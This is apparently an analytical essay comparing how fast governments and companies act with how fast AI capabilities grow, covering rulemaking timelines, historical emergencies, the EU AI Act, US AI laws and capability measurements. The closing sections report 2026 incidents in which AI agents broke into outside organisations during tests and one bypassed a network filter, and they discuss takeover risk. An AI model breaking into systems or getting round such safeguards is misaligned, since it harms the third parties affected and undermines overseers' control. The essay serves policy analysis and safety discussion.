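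Modern agencies can rush too. The fastest of OSHA's 58 standards took 15 months and updated the exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals at once. A court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not analysed each chemical in enough detail, and many of the limits that remained dated from around 1970. More generally, Carrigan and Mills found in *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* (2019) that rules completed faster appear more likely to lose in court. An analysis of more than 520,000 official documents, described on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment, suggests that proposed rules often change a good deal before they become final. Some of those changes presumably correct mistakes.

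People have some legal protection while they wait for new rules. American employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, and OSHA can enforce it without a specific standard. In 2009, OSHA used that duty against a large retailer after a holiday crowd crushed one of its workers to death. Courts can also act before legislatures do. In 1916, fifty years before Congress passed the vehicle-safety law, New York's highest court let Donald MacPherson sue Buick over a defective wheel, even though he had bought the car from a dealer.

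Those remedies also take time. MacPherson's case was decided about six years after his 1910 accident. Lawsuits usually come after someone has been hurt, and they need a defendant who can pay, so they work well enough for a faulty wheel but would be of little use after a catastrophe.

Much of the time it takes to make a rule doesn't improve it, such as the time spent waiting for staff to finish other work. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking*, a study of more than 11,000 American rules, found evidence that agencies sometimes delay rules on purpose when the political climate is against them and hurry when it is favourable. Even careful research loses value if it takes too long. A two-year-old survey of how factories use a chemical is probably still accurate today, but if the economy doubled every year, the survey would describe an economy a quarter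 of its current size.

### How many would finish in time

The table compares the length of these processes with a four-year and a one-year doubling of world output, assuming that each process starts on the first day of the doubling and goes no faster than usual.

| Process | Typical time | Done within a four-year doubling? | Done within a one-year doubling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rule, draft to final | 1 year | Yes | Only just |
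| Major US rule, first notice to final | 1.1 years | Yes | No, though 46% are |
| EU directive, proposal to application | about 3.7 years | Yes, narrowly | No |
| Multilateral treaty, talks to entry into force | 4.9 years | No, though 3 of 11 were | No |
| OSHA standard, first notice to final | 7.8 years | No, though 13 of 58 were | No |
| Ozone layer, warning to binding rule | 14.5 years | No | No |
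| Nuclear weapons, warning to binding rule | 24.7 years | No | No |
| US car safety, warning to binding rule | 68 years | No | No |

Three of the eight would typically finish within a four-year doubling, and one would just about finish within a one-year doubling. The timings for all three start only after officials have noticed a problem and begun to prepare a response. If the EU first took as long to accept a warning as American scientists and officials did in the ozone case, the directive would take nearly six years, which is too long for even a four-year doubling.

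## How fast institutions can move at their best

Most of these durations are from ordinary times, when officials have other work to do and few people are frightened. In emergencies, governments have sometimes acted within days, but the best-known fast responses had advantages that a response to AI might lack.

### Four emergencies

By March 1933, thousands of American banks had failed in the previous three years, and people were rushing to exchange paper dollars for gold. On 1 March, George Harrison, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Washington that his bank's gold had fallen below the legal minimum. Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933* describes what followed. Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March and closed every bank in the country at 1 a.m. on 6 March. Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act on 9 March, and the first banks reopened on 13 March. By 15 March, banks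 with 90% of the country's banking resources were open again.

Greene's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933* quotes the Treasury secretary praising the "extraordinary rapidity" of Congress. But officials had started work before Roosevelt took office. His order closing the banks followed drafts they had written for his predecessor, Herbert Hoover, who refused to meet the officials pressing him to act. According to Financial History (2023), Hoover's Treasury team stayed on to help write the new law, which also retroactively confirmed Roosevelt's power to close the banks.

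American industry took years to convert to war production. In May 1940, days after Germany invaded France, Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942 and 96,000 in 1944. British and French orders had already started the expansion, and the government paid for many of the new plants. Even so, Ford began work on its Willow Run bomber factory in spring 1941 and didn't reach its target of about one bomber an hour until 1944.

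The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG under a 1932 emergency power. The House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue bill on 29 September, share prices plunged, and Congress passed it four days later. By the end of October, the Treasury had put more than $100 billion into the largest banks. Its staff had already sketched a rescue plan, named "Break the Glass", in April.

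Parts of the response to Covid-19 were very slow, but vaccine development was very fast. Wuhan's health authorities reported an unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019, and scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. The first volunteer received an experimental vaccine on 16 March, a week before Britain told people to stay at home. Britain began vaccinating the public on 8 December. New vaccines had usually taken many years. These were faster partly because researchers had already worked on related viruses and governments paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work.

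| Emergency | Earlier warning | Crisis begins | First major step | Main remedy in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, 1933 | Waves of bank failures from late 1930 | 1 March 1933 | All banks close, after 5 days | Most of the banking system reopens, after 2 weeks |
| US war production | War in Europe from September 1939 | 7 December 1941 | Civilian car production ends, after 2 months | Aircraft output peaks, after 27 months |
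| US banks, 2008 | Credit markets seize up in August 2007 | 15 September 2008 | AIG rescue, after 1 day | Public money reaches the largest banks, after 6 weeks |
| Covid-19 | SARS outbreak, 2003 | 31 December 2019 | US national emergency, after 10 weeks | Public vaccination begins, after 11 months |

Even the fastest of the four responses took more than a year, counting from the earlier warning. All four are among the fastest large responses on record, so they show how fast institutions can move but are weak evidence of how fast they are likely to move.

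Countries that had prepared for an epidemic responded sooner to Covid-19. Taiwan began inspecting passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. After an outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015, South Korea had changed its law so that regulators could approve tests quickly, and they approved the first Covid-19 test on 4 February 2020. American regulators didn't let most laboratories use their own tests until 29 February.

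### Ignored warnings and hasty decisions

Warnings without a crisis have often achieved little. In 1998 Brooksley Born, head of the agency that oversees American futures markets, asked whether the mostly unregulated trade in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset) needed new rules. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve opposed her, and in 2000 Congress barred the agency from regulating most of that trade. In 2008 AIG needed a government rescue, largely because of derivatives it had sold as insurance on mortgage securities.

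The United States also had recent warnings about pandemics. It handed out about 85 million high-grade masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had hardly replaced them by 2020. In 2019, federal and state officials rehearsed their response to an imagined flu pandemic that began in China. They found that they would run short of equipment and be unsure who was in charge, and both problems occurred in the real pandemic a few months later.

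Speed has also led to serious mistakes. In February 1942, the month car factories stopped making civilian cars, Roosevelt signed the order that allowed the army to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast and hold them in camps. Congress didn't apologise until 1988.

In 1976, after a new strain of flu infected soldiers at an American army base, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people in ten weeks. The feared pandemic never came, and the vaccine appeared to cause a nerve disorder in about one person in 100,000. A slower programme would have done less harm, but it would also have saved fewer lives if the pandemic had come. Officials facing an uncertain danger from AI would have the same difficulty in deciding how fast to act, and they would know less about the danger than doctors in 1976 knew about flu.

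### Would a gradual takeoff create the same conditions?

In all four emergencies, the harm was obvious and most people in power came to agree on its cause. Officials had legal powers they could use or stretch, governments could find the money, and someone had already been working on a remedy.

Money would probably be the easiest of these to find. If taxes take a constant share of output, government revenue doubles when output does, in this case every four years. Revenue could grow more slowly than output if most of the gains go to a few companies that governments struggle to tax.

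Gradualists have a good argument, described in Astral Codex Ten, that a gradual takeoff would make it obvious that something enormous was happening before the situation became desperate, leaving time to bring governments on board. The post also illustrates Yudkowsky's side with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only roughly. Somebody publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

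Small accidents would help institutions prepare for large ones, provided the two were similar. But gradual change may never produce a shock like the collapse of Lehman Brothers on 15 September 2008, which convinced policymakers all at once that they had to act. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) proposes agreeing in advance on a trigger for action, such as the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. A trigger could replace the shock, but governments would need data from inside AI companies to know when it had been reached.

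Agreement on the cause would be harder to reach in a takeoff than in the run on the banks. Hardly anyone benefited from the bank run, but in a takeoff many people would be getting richer from the technology that others wanted to restrict. Those who were profiting would have reason to blame job losses on trade or interest rates, and to blame attacks only on the criminals who carried them out.

Legislatures can create emergency powers in advance. Roosevelt relied on a law from 1917, and American regulators authorized Covid vaccines under one from 2004. But such powers are of limited use without clear rules. Lawfare argues that an arbitrary review process for AI models, with unknown standards and contested legal authority, is unlikely to make them reliably safer.

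The biggest gap between AI and other emergencies is the lack of a known remedy. Software companies know how to repair a security flaw, and governments know how to pay unemployment benefits, but researchers have no generally accepted way to make sure that a highly capable AI system isn't deceiving its overseers. Governments could still order a pause, much as Roosevelt closed the banks to gain time. But the bank holiday lasted only a week for most banks, and officials already knew roughly how to reopen them. A pause in AI development might have to last for years, while other countries carried on.

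### Using AI to speed up government

AI might make governments faster too. It could provide cheap expert labour to collect evidence, draft rules, check whether companies obey them, forecast their effects and look for compromises in negotiations.

Suppose a rule takes three years: fifteen months to gather evidence, nine for drafting and analysis, and twelve for public comment, hearings and final decisions. If AI made the first two stages ten times as fast, the rule would take a little over fourteen months, and even if it made them instant, the rule would still take a year. Institutions could then start and finish many more rules within a four-year doubling of output, but hardly any within a one-year doubling.

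The gain could be smaller, because companies would have AI too. A manufacturer that now sends an agency fifty pages of objections could send five thousand, with a separate analysis for each objection. The agency's AI could read them, but officials would still have to decide which objections were right.

Some waiting periods exist only because of procedural rules. Advisers to American regulators met to consider Pfizer's Covid vaccine a month after the company announced its trial results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that one reason for the wait may have been a requirement to give fifteen days' public notice of such meetings. A legislature can shorten a notice period, and a government that expected a takeoff could look for such rules now.

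Other steps take time for good reasons. Voters need to see what a government has done before they can judge it. A defendant needs time to prepare a case, and a jury has to hear both sides. Governments come to trust each other partly by seeing whether they keep their promises. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI could help by checking whether countries obey a treaty without revealing their other secrets. Countries might then need less trust in each other, but each would still have to believe that its rival hadn't tampered with the AI inspector.

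"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes a thought experiment in which the scientific and political changes of the past century happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Nothing important would change if people also thought ten times as fast, but at their normal speed it would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

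A government could avoid these limits by letting AI make the decisions. Its response time might fall to minutes, but people would give up some of the control that the rules were supposed to protect. A court that let AI decide every case in a second would still need a slower process to check whether the AI was deciding fairly.

Governments may also be slow to use the AI help available to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the best public models. Leaders also tend to choose advisers who are familiar and share their views, and they might choose AI advice the same way. These habits are easier to change before a crisis than during one.

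Cunningham and colleagues expect regulators, courts and democratic procedures to lag behind if AI progress starts to accelerate by itself. They add that rapid change could temporarily give political elites much more power, which they could use to capture the institutions meant to restrain them. Adjustment costs might also rise with the speed of change, as some economists think they did when Chinese imports displaced American manufacturing workers in the 2000s. If so, even a government that kept pace with the technology could face heavier losses than in a slower transition.

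Institutions can sometimes stop things faster than they can regulate them. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least twenty American data-centre projects. A town council can refuse a building permit without having a view on superintelligence. If progress continues to depend on more computing power, enough refusals could lengthen the takeoff, although they might also push construction to places with weaker rules.

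### Problems that can't wait for better AI

If AI is going to become so capable, people might leave most of these problems to it. They would still need to work on alignment, because a badly misaligned superintelligence would take over, while a well-aligned one could solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. They think, for example, that searching for new drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better, and that most work on nanotechnology can wait too.

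They give several reasons not to leave other problems for AI to solve later. One is that some will arrive before AI can solve them. A small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize a country, and would then control the more advanced AI that everyone else had hoped would help. AI might also flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods before it can reliably detect them.

Other opportunities close early. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant one has been in force for nearly sixty years. People also take time to learn, and politicians and chief executives usually stay in their jobs for years. Whoever holds those jobs when the takeoff begins may therefore make most of the important decisions, using what they already know.

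Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future wealth to a one-in-five chance of all of it. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to share. But a country with overwhelming power could break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible would be very hard. Their argument about slow institutions is stronger, since it depends only on new treaties and agencies still taking years to set up.

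Little would be lost by doing much of the preparation, even if the takeoff never came. The officials who drafted an order for Hoover lost only a few days' work when he didn't use it, and the draft later saved Roosevelt time when he had almost none. Governments could likewise write emergency AI laws, train staff and decide who would be in charge. But a draft written for the wrong emergency may not help much, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many of the challenges to be ones nobody has thought of yet.

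### How long before a dangerous ability spreads

Governments can also try to make society less vulnerable to AI. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. They argue that controlling which systems companies build gets harder as the number of developers grows, and blocks good uses along with bad ones. Adaptation reduces the damage a system can do without restricting the system itself. For example, a hospital with working backups loses less in a cyberattack, whoever the attacker is.

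In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner asks how much time there is to act. She is replying to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding models and building in safeguards. Toner objects that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Only a few companies can build the best model of the day, but a couple of years later an equally capable model may run on a good home computer.

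She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin with a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large garden, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that limiting actual nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, constant inspection and even military confrontation, although these weapons depend on a scarce material. Controlling AI permanently in this way would probably be harder and much more intrusive.

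Toner therefore proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and when it is widely available. During this time, governments could help power and water companies improve their security, and developers could use the best models to build defensive tools. For biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these only as examples, since she isn't an expert in either field.

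The buffer's length depends partly on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have estimated this lag, as has Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag of open models |
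|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier average | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | about 8 months |

The shortest estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, though the difference may partly reflect how people ran the private tests. Doubling Epoch AI's estimate of four months would give eight, which matches CAISI's. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) also found that Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, was well behind the newest closed models on cyber tasks. A reasonable estimate of the lag is four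 to eight months. The Decoder reports that open models are also much cheaper to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards.

Six months would have been enough for either bank rescue, but not for the Covid vaccines or a typical American regulation. Hospitals that take years to install a defence would have to start before the first closed model gained the dangerous ability. Good forecasts therefore matter as much as the lag itself, because they let the work begin earlier. Toner also supports modest delays before companies release dangerous abilities openly. She says one such buffer had already begun in biology, since OpenAI had reported in 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

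Toner is much less hopeful if progress is very fast. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." A new technique could also suddenly improve models that people have already downloaded, leaving no time to adapt. Her proposal is about people misusing AI, and she doubts that adaptation would work as well against AI systems that are themselves trying to take control.

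A takeoff could shorten or lengthen the lag between open models and the leading companies' models. If open models stayed the same number of benchmark points behind while progress became twice as fast, a four-month lag would shrink to two. But if the leading companies' own models did more and more of their research, those companies might pull further ahead. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small lead in skill could then become a very large lead in power. Defenders would have more time to prepare for misuse by criminals and terrorists, but they would depend much more on the few companies or governments that controlled the best systems.

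## How governments and companies have kept up with AI since 2021

Since 2021, governments have written laws for AI and companies have had to deal with failures of their own AI systems, so their responses can now be timed directly. Most of this record shows institutions working at roughly their normal speed, because no government has yet faced an AI emergency as clear as the bank run of 1933.

### Europe's AI Act

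The European Commission proposed the AI Act, a broad law covering everything from hiring software to chatbots, on 21 April 2021. Parliament and the member governments adopted it in spring 2024, about 37 months later, nearly twice the average for EU laws of the period. The Act entered into force that August, but most of its duties start later, and in July 2026 an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed some of them. The main dates below come from The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

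| Part of the AI Act | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force, with almost no duties yet | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission's power to fine those makers | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 79 |
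| High-risk duties, AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 87 |

The 2021 proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, which probably took longer as a result.

The bans and the rules for general-purpose models have kept to their timetable, but the Omnibus postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, which help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, said the delay would give time to finish the technical standards and guidelines that companies need, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The amendment also mentions delays in setting up national authorities. For stand-alone systems, putting the law into effect will take 42 months, longer than it took to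 agree on it, whereas deciding was by far the slowest stage with nuclear weapons, CFCs and cars.

The amendment went much faster. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, only days before the high-risk duties would have applied, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). During those eight months, lawmakers also added a ban, which Parliament had asked for, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. The Omnibus also gave the EU's AI Office powers to inspect companies and impose daily penalties, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). So the EU can legislate on AI within a year, at least when a fixed deadline is approaching.

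Critics dislike the postponement for opposite reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus did not fix this, so that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reports the fear that many systems will never have to comply. The Act doesn't apply to a high-risk system already on the market on the starting date unless its maker changes the design significantly. A company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it indefinitely without meeting the high-risk duties. The sixteen-month delay allows more systems to become exempt and gives companies a reason to start selling the riskiest ones before the starting date.

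### American laws and the agreements of September 2026

American states have moved faster than the EU, with narrower laws. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill on the most powerful models. A milder successor, SB 53, was introduced in January 2025 and has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, was introduced in March 2025 and applies from January 2027, 22 months later. In July 2026, Illinois's governor signed SB 315, which requires audits from 2028. Congress has passed nothing comparable.

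These laws require less than the AI Act, which partly explains the speed. They also leave developers to write most of the content. Anthropic, for example, wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another as its main policy. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, cites this as evidence that companies can comply with such a law on paper.

At the federal level, the main result so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement that creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets out four layers of control:

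- The company monitors its models during training and use, and prevents them from hacking systems they have no business in.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- A committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The accord leaves the companies to develop standards together. On the same day, an executive order told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allowed, and to propose a definition of it within 60 days.

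Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a continuing dialogue between the two governments. Neither is a treaty, but the channel could be useful long before the two countries agree on any limits, and leaders could set it up without waiting for ratification.

### What AI could do on the same dates

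Two measures show how far AI advanced while these laws were being prepared: METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. In the table, the time horizons for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026). METR later lowered some recent values by up to a fifth. The last horizon comes from METR's 20 November update, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

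| Date | Model | Time horizon | Epoch index | The AI Act at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 126 | Lawmakers still negotiating |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 150 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | 167 | Power to fine their makers one month old |

If a working week is forty hours, the horizon grew nearly 700-fold in three and a half years, doubling about every four and a half months. METR's latest estimate is that it doubles every 3.6 months.

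The longest time-horizon measurements are very rough. In May 2026, METR warned on its running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, but its full title ends with "are getting harder to measure". Changing the tasks can also move the results a good deal. When METR revised its test suite in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89.

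Forecasters have had trouble keeping up too. In January 2026, Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Seven weeks later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called that guess much too conservative, because METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That estimate was weak evidence by itself, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but the working-week horizon reported in November is close to the top of her January range.

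AI looks less capable on work inside AI companies. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, which would put the 50% horizon on that work at only two or three hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. He finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

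Naam is probably right about the level, but the growth is harder to dismiss. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours, and in October they completed 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. This implies that the length of task they could complete 23% of the time doubled in less than seven months. However, staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, which could bias the comparison either way.

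AI's judgement is a weak point in both kinds of evidence. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised. A takeoff that depends on AI choosing good research directions may therefore be further away than the time horizons alone suggest.

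### Is progress speeding up?

The Epoch index rises more steadily than the time horizon. Epoch AI puts the pace at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site.

METR reported a larger acceleration at Anthropic, where its researchers worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with access to training data, unreleased models and staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and was confident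 that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

That is stronger evidence that AI is speeding up AI research than the engineers' own estimates. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. The index, however, covers work that is easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to take much of the result on trust.

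The finding doesn't show whether the acceleration would sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up while staff and chips stay fixed, and neither stayed fixed at Anthropic. METR saw nothing that would clearly stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

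### How much changes while a law is in preparation

The European Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose AI models 1,929 days after the AI Act was proposed. According to METR, the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every 196.5 days on average since 2019. At that rate, it doubles nearly ten times in 1,929 days, growing by a factor of about 900.

Recent doublings have been faster, and small differences in the doubling time greatly change the total increase. With a doubling every four months, the two years between the Act's entry into force and that power contain six doublings, a 64-fold increase. With a doubling every 89 days, as in METR's January estimate, the increase is about 300-fold.

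If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow 16-fold during the sixteen-month postponement of the high-risk duties. It would grow about 22-fold at METR's latest rate and about 5-fold if it doubled every seven months. At 14 points a year, Epoch's index would rise about 19 points over the same period, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. People will probably find "16 times" more alarming than "19 points", though both figures are for the same delay.

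Neither number measures danger. A model with a twenty-hour horizon isn't twice as dangerous as one with a ten-hour horizon, because most long tasks are harmless and some dangerous ones are short. Much of the AI Act also doesn't go out of date when models improve, just as a ban on fraud wouldn't.

Rules that refer to a technical quantity become outdated much faster than rules that don't. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, then after three years a model trained just below the threshold can match one that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, so it can keep up if officials review the threshold often enough.

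Yearly reviews may be too infrequent. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold between annual reports. Sarma and colleagues say annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s. They suggest agreeing on signs that would force governments to reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. The first sign could be less than a year away on METR's tasks but looks more distant on OpenAI's own work, so governments would have to decide beforehand which measurements count.

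### Incidents and pauses in 2026

AI companies have recently had to respond to emergencies of their own. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI realized that its agents were probably responsible and began to contain them. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

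OpenAI reacted faster the next time. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had announced a much wider pause, covering almost all training and testing in which its most capable models used tools.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, going back to April. At the end of August, it said it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

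| Incident | When it began | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI begins containment, 20 July | 9 days |
| | | OpenAI announces training pause, 18 August | 38 days |
| OpenAI agent gets round a network filter | 20 September | OpenAI announces wider pause, by 25 September | 5 days at most |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | April | Anthropic tells the public, 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
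| AI agents get into a Medicare portal | June | Government receives notice, September | about 3 months |

Once they knew what had happened, the companies stopped their systems within days. They were much slower to notice incidents or tell anyone about them. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. The delay over Medicare is especially troubling because a system's operator can't repair a weakness or warn users until it knows about the breach. The true record may be worse, since the table includes only incidents that became public.

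New laws may shorten some of these delays. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. But SB 53 defines critical incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a breach that hurts nobody may not count.

### Companies compared with governments

A company can stop a training run in an afternoon and restart it whenever it likes, because it owns the computers and needs nobody's consent. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October after the model failed to stay reliably within its instructions, but launched its successor on 17 November, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports. That was 58 days after the incident with the network filter. OpenAI may well have fixed the problem by then, but outsiders have little way of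 checking.

Besides pausing, OpenAI increased its documented work on safety and alignment by 77% between January and September. This was the largest absolute increase of any of its research areas, and the work grew faster after the July attack. A company can move researchers to a new problem within weeks, while a public agency may need a new budget and a year of recruitment.

Governments can bind every company at once, including the reluctant ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Over the four years he uses for comparison, AI went from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

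But governments can act quickly when they already have the power to do so. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, four months after its launch, under a privacy law that had applied since 2018. OpenAI restored the service within a month, after adding privacy notices and ways to object to the use of personal data. The block covered only one product in one country, and the regulator was enforcing rules on personal data, not assessing the model's capabilities. The White House accord came 80 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. That is fast for an agreement between a government and six companies, but it relied on the companies' consent.

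### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

He thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models show deception and cheating that researchers can study. He wrote that if a slowdown gained "an extra year or two" before AI became dangerously capable, alignment researchers could use the time to greatly reduce the risk.

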